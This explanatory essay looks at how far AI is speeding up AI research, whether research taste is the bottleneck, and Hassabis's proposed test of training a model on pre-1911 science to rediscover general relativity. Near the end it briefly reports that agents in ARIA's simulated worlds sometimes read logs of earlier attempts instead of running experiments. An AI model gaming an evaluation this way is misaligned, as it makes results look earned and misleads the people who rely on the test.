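METR's figures cover progress on well-specified tasks, and METR says their link to broader capability is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also doubts how far they apply to complex real-world work. Read directly, the figures show that the abilities they measure are improving faster, but those abilities do not include research taste.

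But the rate at which benchmark scores improve also gives some indirect information about research taste, even if the benchmarks don't test it. The scores are the product of Anthropic's research, which involves many hard-to-check decisions about which experiments to run and which results to believe. If AI has made the whole process produce better models much faster, either AI is making some of those decisions well or the people making them were not the main constraint.

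How much information depends on a piece of arithmetic that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share u of the original work does not get faster, and the rest becomes s times as fast, then:

total speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

Suppose a researcher spends two weeks of a ten-week project deciding what to do and eight weeks writing code and running experiments. If AI makes the coding and experiments eight times as fast, they take one week and the whole project takes three, a speed-up of about 3.3 times. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed 5, or 1/u, where u is the share of the original time spent deciding what to do.

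The share of project time spent deciding also rises, from 20% to 67%. OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of people's effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

METR's figures place only a loose limit on u. Growth of 1.9 times with AI's help, compared with about 1.2 times without it, means AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6. If we treat that as the speed-up of the research itself, the part that AI has not accelerated can have been at most 1/1.6, or about 60%, of the original work. METR's figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic's researchers spending half their time on decisions that AI can't help with. A tenfold speed-up would set a much tighter limit, of below 10%.

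Growth in the amount of code written can overstate growth in research productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. When code becomes easier to write, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. In one standard economic model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share in research. If that share is a third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code produces 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research.

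A survey described by EconoTimes suggests a more modest benefit. To keep the coding agents, the median researcher at OpenAI would accept losing 30% of the compute available to their team, or 40% of the people on it. By those answers, the agents are worth about as much as having 1.4 times the compute or 1.7 times the staff. But the question was hypothetical, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was helping them.

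### Is taste the bottleneck?

Some evidence suggests that AI still falls short of human researchers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In the next-step study, Claude models usually did worse than researchers when the researcher's choice was already strong. The nine agents working on weak-to-strong training needed people to spread them out.

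None of this separates taste from other skills. An agent may fail at an important part of training because it can't manage a large, fragile computer system, and the 25% success rate on code for serving models suggests that ordinary engineering is still a serious obstacle. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered taste and dismissed it or had no way to measure it.

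There are also signs that companies have more ideas than they can test. Wen and colleagues write that alignment research has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. In August, new security rules restricted OpenAI's work on its Astra models. Compute for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers ran other work instead, which made up about 85% of the loss. They evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run. It is unknown whether those experiments were as good as the ones they replaced. A long queue of ideas also doesn't prove taste, since a researcher who can't tell good ideas from bad ones will have a longer queue than one who can.

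Amdahl's law may also be the wrong model for taste, because it weights each part of the work by the time it takes. Choosing what to work on can take an afternoon and determine whether the next three months produce anything. In that case, taste affects how much all the other work produces, and poor taste reduces progress without setting an upper limit on it.

In an invented example, a researcher can choose ten experiments a month, and 30% of them succeed. An agent with worse taste can choose 100, of which 10% succeed. If there is enough compute to run them all, the agent produces ten successes and the researcher three. If there is only enough for 20 experiments, the agent produces two and the researcher still produces three. The agent's taste is the same in both cases but is a bottleneck only when compute is scarce.

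Compute therefore largely determines how much taste matters. The weak-to-strong experiment allowed many attempts because each training run used small models and took less than two hours. Even a large company has enough compute for only a few attempts at training a leading model. OpenAI says compute already limits progress and may matter more as other obstacles shrink. If it does, weak taste could hold research back more, even as agents get better at everything else.

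## Could an AI that knows only the science of 1911 find general relativity?

AI companies' research mostly improves systems that people already know how to build. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether AI can make a much rarer kind of discovery. Developers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces the proposal to an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026.

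程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system would have to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including the one on special relativity. The year matters because Einstein had published part of the answer to the 1911 version before its cutoff.

### Einstein's route

Heavy and light objects fall equally fast. In Newton's physics this is a coincidence. One property of an object determines how strongly gravity pulls it, another determines how hard it is to accelerate, and the two happen to be equal. By 1889 the physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in 20 million, and few people thought it needed explaining. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone in free fall would not feel their own weight. He took the coincidence to be a law: no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration.

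The law had consequences nobody had observed. Suppose a lift three metres wide accelerates through empty space at 9.8 m/s², which feels like gravity on Earth. Light crosses a lift of width L in time L/c, during which the floor moves ½g(L/c)² closer to the light. To a passenger, the light drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct value.

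The missing half comes from the curvature of space. Einstein approached this idea by thinking about a spinning disc. In special relativity, moving rulers shorten in their direction of travel, so more rulers fit around the rim of a spinning disc than a still one, while the number across it stays the same. The circumference divided by the diameter is then more than π, which is impossible in ordinary geometry. Einstein didn't know the mathematics he needed, so in 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help, and Grossmann found it in earlier work on curved spaces.

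They then considered equations close to the final ones but rejected them, because they mistakenly thought the equations would not give Newton's results for weak gravity. Mercury's orbit rotates by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and the theory they published in 1913 accounted for only 18 of them. Einstein kept that theory for two more years. In late 1915 he dropped it and went back to the approach he had rejected, which led to equations that accounted for all 43.

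A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore read Einstein's own account of which fact mattered, but it would still have to find the new geometry and correct its own mistakes. A model with a 1901 cutoff would start with much less of the answer.

### What discovery requires

Einstein's route suggests that discovery involves finding problems, noticing anomalies, changing the frame, revising beliefs, persisting without feedback, and learning from one's own work.

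Few physicists in 1911 thought gravity urgently needed a new theory, and Max Planck reportedly advised Einstein against looking for one. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) argues that formulating the question is often the discovery itself, and that AI systems lack this skill. Hassabis also considers formulating questions the next hurdle for AI, according to 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). The simulated rooms with altered laws of physics offer some support, because models that weren't given a question hardly ever established the law. But GPT-6 Astra, the best model, occasionally did, so it has at least some of this ability.

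Astra succeeded in one room because it noticed a ball behaving strangely. Einstein's main clue was that objects fall at the same rate, a fact that agreed with Newton's theory and appeared in textbooks. Learning to predict text gives a model no reason to treat such a fact as surprising. Recognizing that an accepted fact needs explaining may be harder than noticing an anomaly.

Mercury's orbit was a well-known anomaly, and it led people to wrong explanations. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. Later work on the Moon's orbit ruled this out, but a program that searches for the best-fitting equation could easily suggest it. Einstein instead treated gravity as geometry.

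Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models cannot make such a change. He distinguishes induction (inferring a rule from many cases), deduction (applying a rule to a case) and abduction (proposing a new rule that would explain the facts). Einstein had too few observations to reach his axioms by induction, and he couldn't deduce them because deduction starts from axioms. A model given those axioms might derive the rest of the theory, but Zahavy considers today's models "structurally incapable" of the jump to the axioms. He thinks they would need to learn from physically consistent simulations of the world.

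The argument shows that Einstein did not generalise from measurements of gravity, but he could have generalised from earlier theories. He modelled relativity on thermodynamics, for instance, which starts from the principle that perpetual motion is impossible. Language models have been trained on text about many such theories. Astra also found the right structure for more than half of the simulated systems in *Unsatz*. Those systems are far simpler than gravity, but the result makes "structurally incapable" look too strong.

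A change of conceptual framework can also be hard to check. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz responded after an 1887 experiment failed to detect the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. He kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it get shorter. Einstein's special relativity later did without the ether. Lorentz's finished theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, so a program that scored theories only on their predictions would give both the same score.

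Ríos-García and colleagues found that AI agents often fail to revise their beliefs when a result contradicts them. But Einstein would also have scored poorly on a test that required prompt revision, since he kept his 1913 theory even though it gave the wrong answer for Mercury's orbit. He eventually did well at working out which assumption to give up.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that training pushes models towards the consensus of a field, but a breakthrough may require pursuing an unpopular idea for years. Astra usually stopped exploring the simulated rooms long before it ran out of turns. Persistence doesn't always lead to a discovery, though. Leslie, discussing Zahavy's paper, suggests that great scientists' deep convictions guide their search where data can't, and gives Einstein's belief in a unified universe as an example. That belief helped him find general relativity, but he also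 spent most of his last 30 years on a unified theory that never worked.

Einstein could return in 1915 to an approach he had rejected, and see why it was right, because he had learned from his own work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to rely on its notes and the text still in its context window. Hassabis thinks longer inputs won't solve this, and that agents need to consolidate memories without forgetting. Better record-keeping helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but those games are much shorter than a four-year investigation.

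Research taste affects all of these. Shalyt and colleagues write that novel ideas are easy to generate, and that the main bottleneck is estimating which ones are worth the effort. They attribute this to a lack of training data, because scientists rarely write down how they make this judgment. AI companies may be better placed than physics departments to collect such data, since they can record whole investigations, including the dead ends. Anthropic's next-step experiment used such records.

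### Models that have read only old texts

Several teams have trained language models from scratch on historical texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on text up to the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares it with talkie and GPT-1900. GPT-1900 comes from Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis, which attempted a version of Hassabis's test.

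| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Easy school science | Past events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 37% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43% | 6% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 2025 | 77% | – |

The science questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would score about 25%. The last column covers only events before each model's cutoff, and answers must give the correct year.

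These models are weak even on their own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie's base version scored 20% on questions of period knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%. Unfamiliar style explains some of the historical models' low scores on modern tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM gained about 4 points and the modern Qwen3-4B lost 12, but Qwen3-4B still scored higher.

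Talkie has shown a limited ability to go beyond its training. Levine and colleagues showed it examples of programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

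Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from the 54 billion tokens of text they trained on. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers containing only words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words. The model still learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to periodicals that began before 1913 and continued for decades, whose volumes the library's records sometimes dated by the year the series started. Talkie's developers used an automatic filter for anachronisms, but their model still learned some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

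Luo and colleagues found that, under their strictest standard, TypewriterLM could recall only about 0.1% of events after its cutoff. But it recalled only 6% of events from before the cutoff. If it recalls leaked events equally badly, its training text could contain more than 1% of the later events. This estimate is very rough, because the 0.1% is a single event.

### Why a failure or a success could mislead

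A model trained on old texts might fail Hassabis's test simply for lack of training data. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of this text is full of scanning errors. In their experiments, training on raw scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

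The text may also lack the necessary physics. TypewriterLM's collection is almost entirely in English, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of it. Einstein wrote his early papers on relativity in German, and a key account of the mathematics Grossmann found for him was in French, so an English-only collection might include neither.

A success could come from leaked knowledge. The journal *Nature* has been published since 1869, so a mistake like the one in TypewriterLM's data could let in its reports on the 1919 eclipse observations that supported general relativity. Modern AI can also leak knowledge during later training. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and a judge trained on modern physics could reward answers that sound like relativity, even if the historical texts contained no trace of it. Experimenters could also leak the answer through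 their questions. For example, asking a model whether gravity might be a kind of geometry would give away the hardest step.

Models strong enough to have a chance at this test already know general relativity, and models that don't know it are too weak. Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). One possible solution is to train a historical model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that a program can check, which would improve its reasoning without showing it any modern physics. Nobody knows how much this would help a model that starts out so weak.

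Other tests avoid the need for old texts. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms, but a model might still recognise the discovery, and it doesn't have to come up with the question itself. Invented worlds with their own laws prevent a model from remembering the answer, but these tests need careful supervision. In early runs of its simulated worlds, ARIA (2026) found that agents sometimes looked through logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

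Hassabis's test does have one advantage over waiting for AI to make a new breakthrough in physics, because we know there was a theory to find in 1911. Shalyt and colleagues point out that simple, testable theories might have run out since then, in which case AI would fail for the same reason as people. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI on known breakthroughs more generally, which would also make it easier to tell skill from luck or a single leak.

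### Good students and revolutionaries

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that better exam results will not lead to this kind of discovery. Wolf was a top student who could predict what his examiners would ask, but he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He suspects that being good at school was part of the problem, and thinks it is a mistake to see Einstein as a scaled-up good student.

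On this view, benchmarks reward models for giving answers that experts already accept, whereas Copernicus had to reject what nearly every book said. Wolf expects current trends to produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He later told Fortune (2025) that models predict what is most likely, whereas discoveries are usually what is most interesting. If good exam habits hinder discovery, benchmarks could fail even to rank models by their ability to make discoveries, because the model with the higher score might be worse at breaking with accepted ideas.

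Part of Wolf's essay is now out of date. He wrote that models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Carl recounts that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why they hadn't, Amodei replied that scaling would change this. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) recalls an earlier quip that models might already have made such connections, but "we just haven't asked them". Both answers look good now that someone has given an AI model Erdős's question about distances and the model has used number theory to settle it.

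But Wolf had also predicted that AI would soon find unusually elegant proofs, and said these would not count because someone else had posed the question. He thinks the equivalent of Einstein's achievement in Go would be inventing the game, not playing a brilliant move. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute his main claim. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) similarly looks for an idea that makes people say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. It warns that experts may disagree about which ideas qualify, since their sense of what is interesting depends partly on fashion.

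Hardly any people pass Wolf's test either. He estimates that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year, and the world has roughly nine million researchers, so the average researcher's chance of making one in a given year is at best about one in five million. Einstein's colleagues had read the same papers, and some, such as Gunnar Nordström, proposed theories of gravity that turned out to be wrong. An AI system that came up with Nordström's theory would fail Hassabis's test but still be an excellent physicist.

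Another reply is that Einstein may have combined ordinary skills unusually well. Other scientists also take coincidences seriously, ask mathematicians for help and correct their mistakes. Suppose a discovery requires success at all six parts described above, and the chance of success at each is independent of the others. Someone with a 30% chance at each part would make the discovery 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶). Doubling each chance to 60% raises this to 4.7%, which is 64 times as high. Steady improvement in each skill could therefore take discoveries from almost unknown to fairly common, without any new kind of skill.

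By the same arithmetic, Wolf would be right if AI had almost no chance at one of the parts. With a 90% chance at five of them and a 1% chance at the sixth, the total is only 0.6%, and further progress on the five would hardly help. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI has such a weakness. Astra's results in the simulated rooms suggest that AI's chance of finding problems, at least small ones, isn't close to zero. There is much less evidence about whether an AI system can pursue an unpopular idea for years and know when to give it up.
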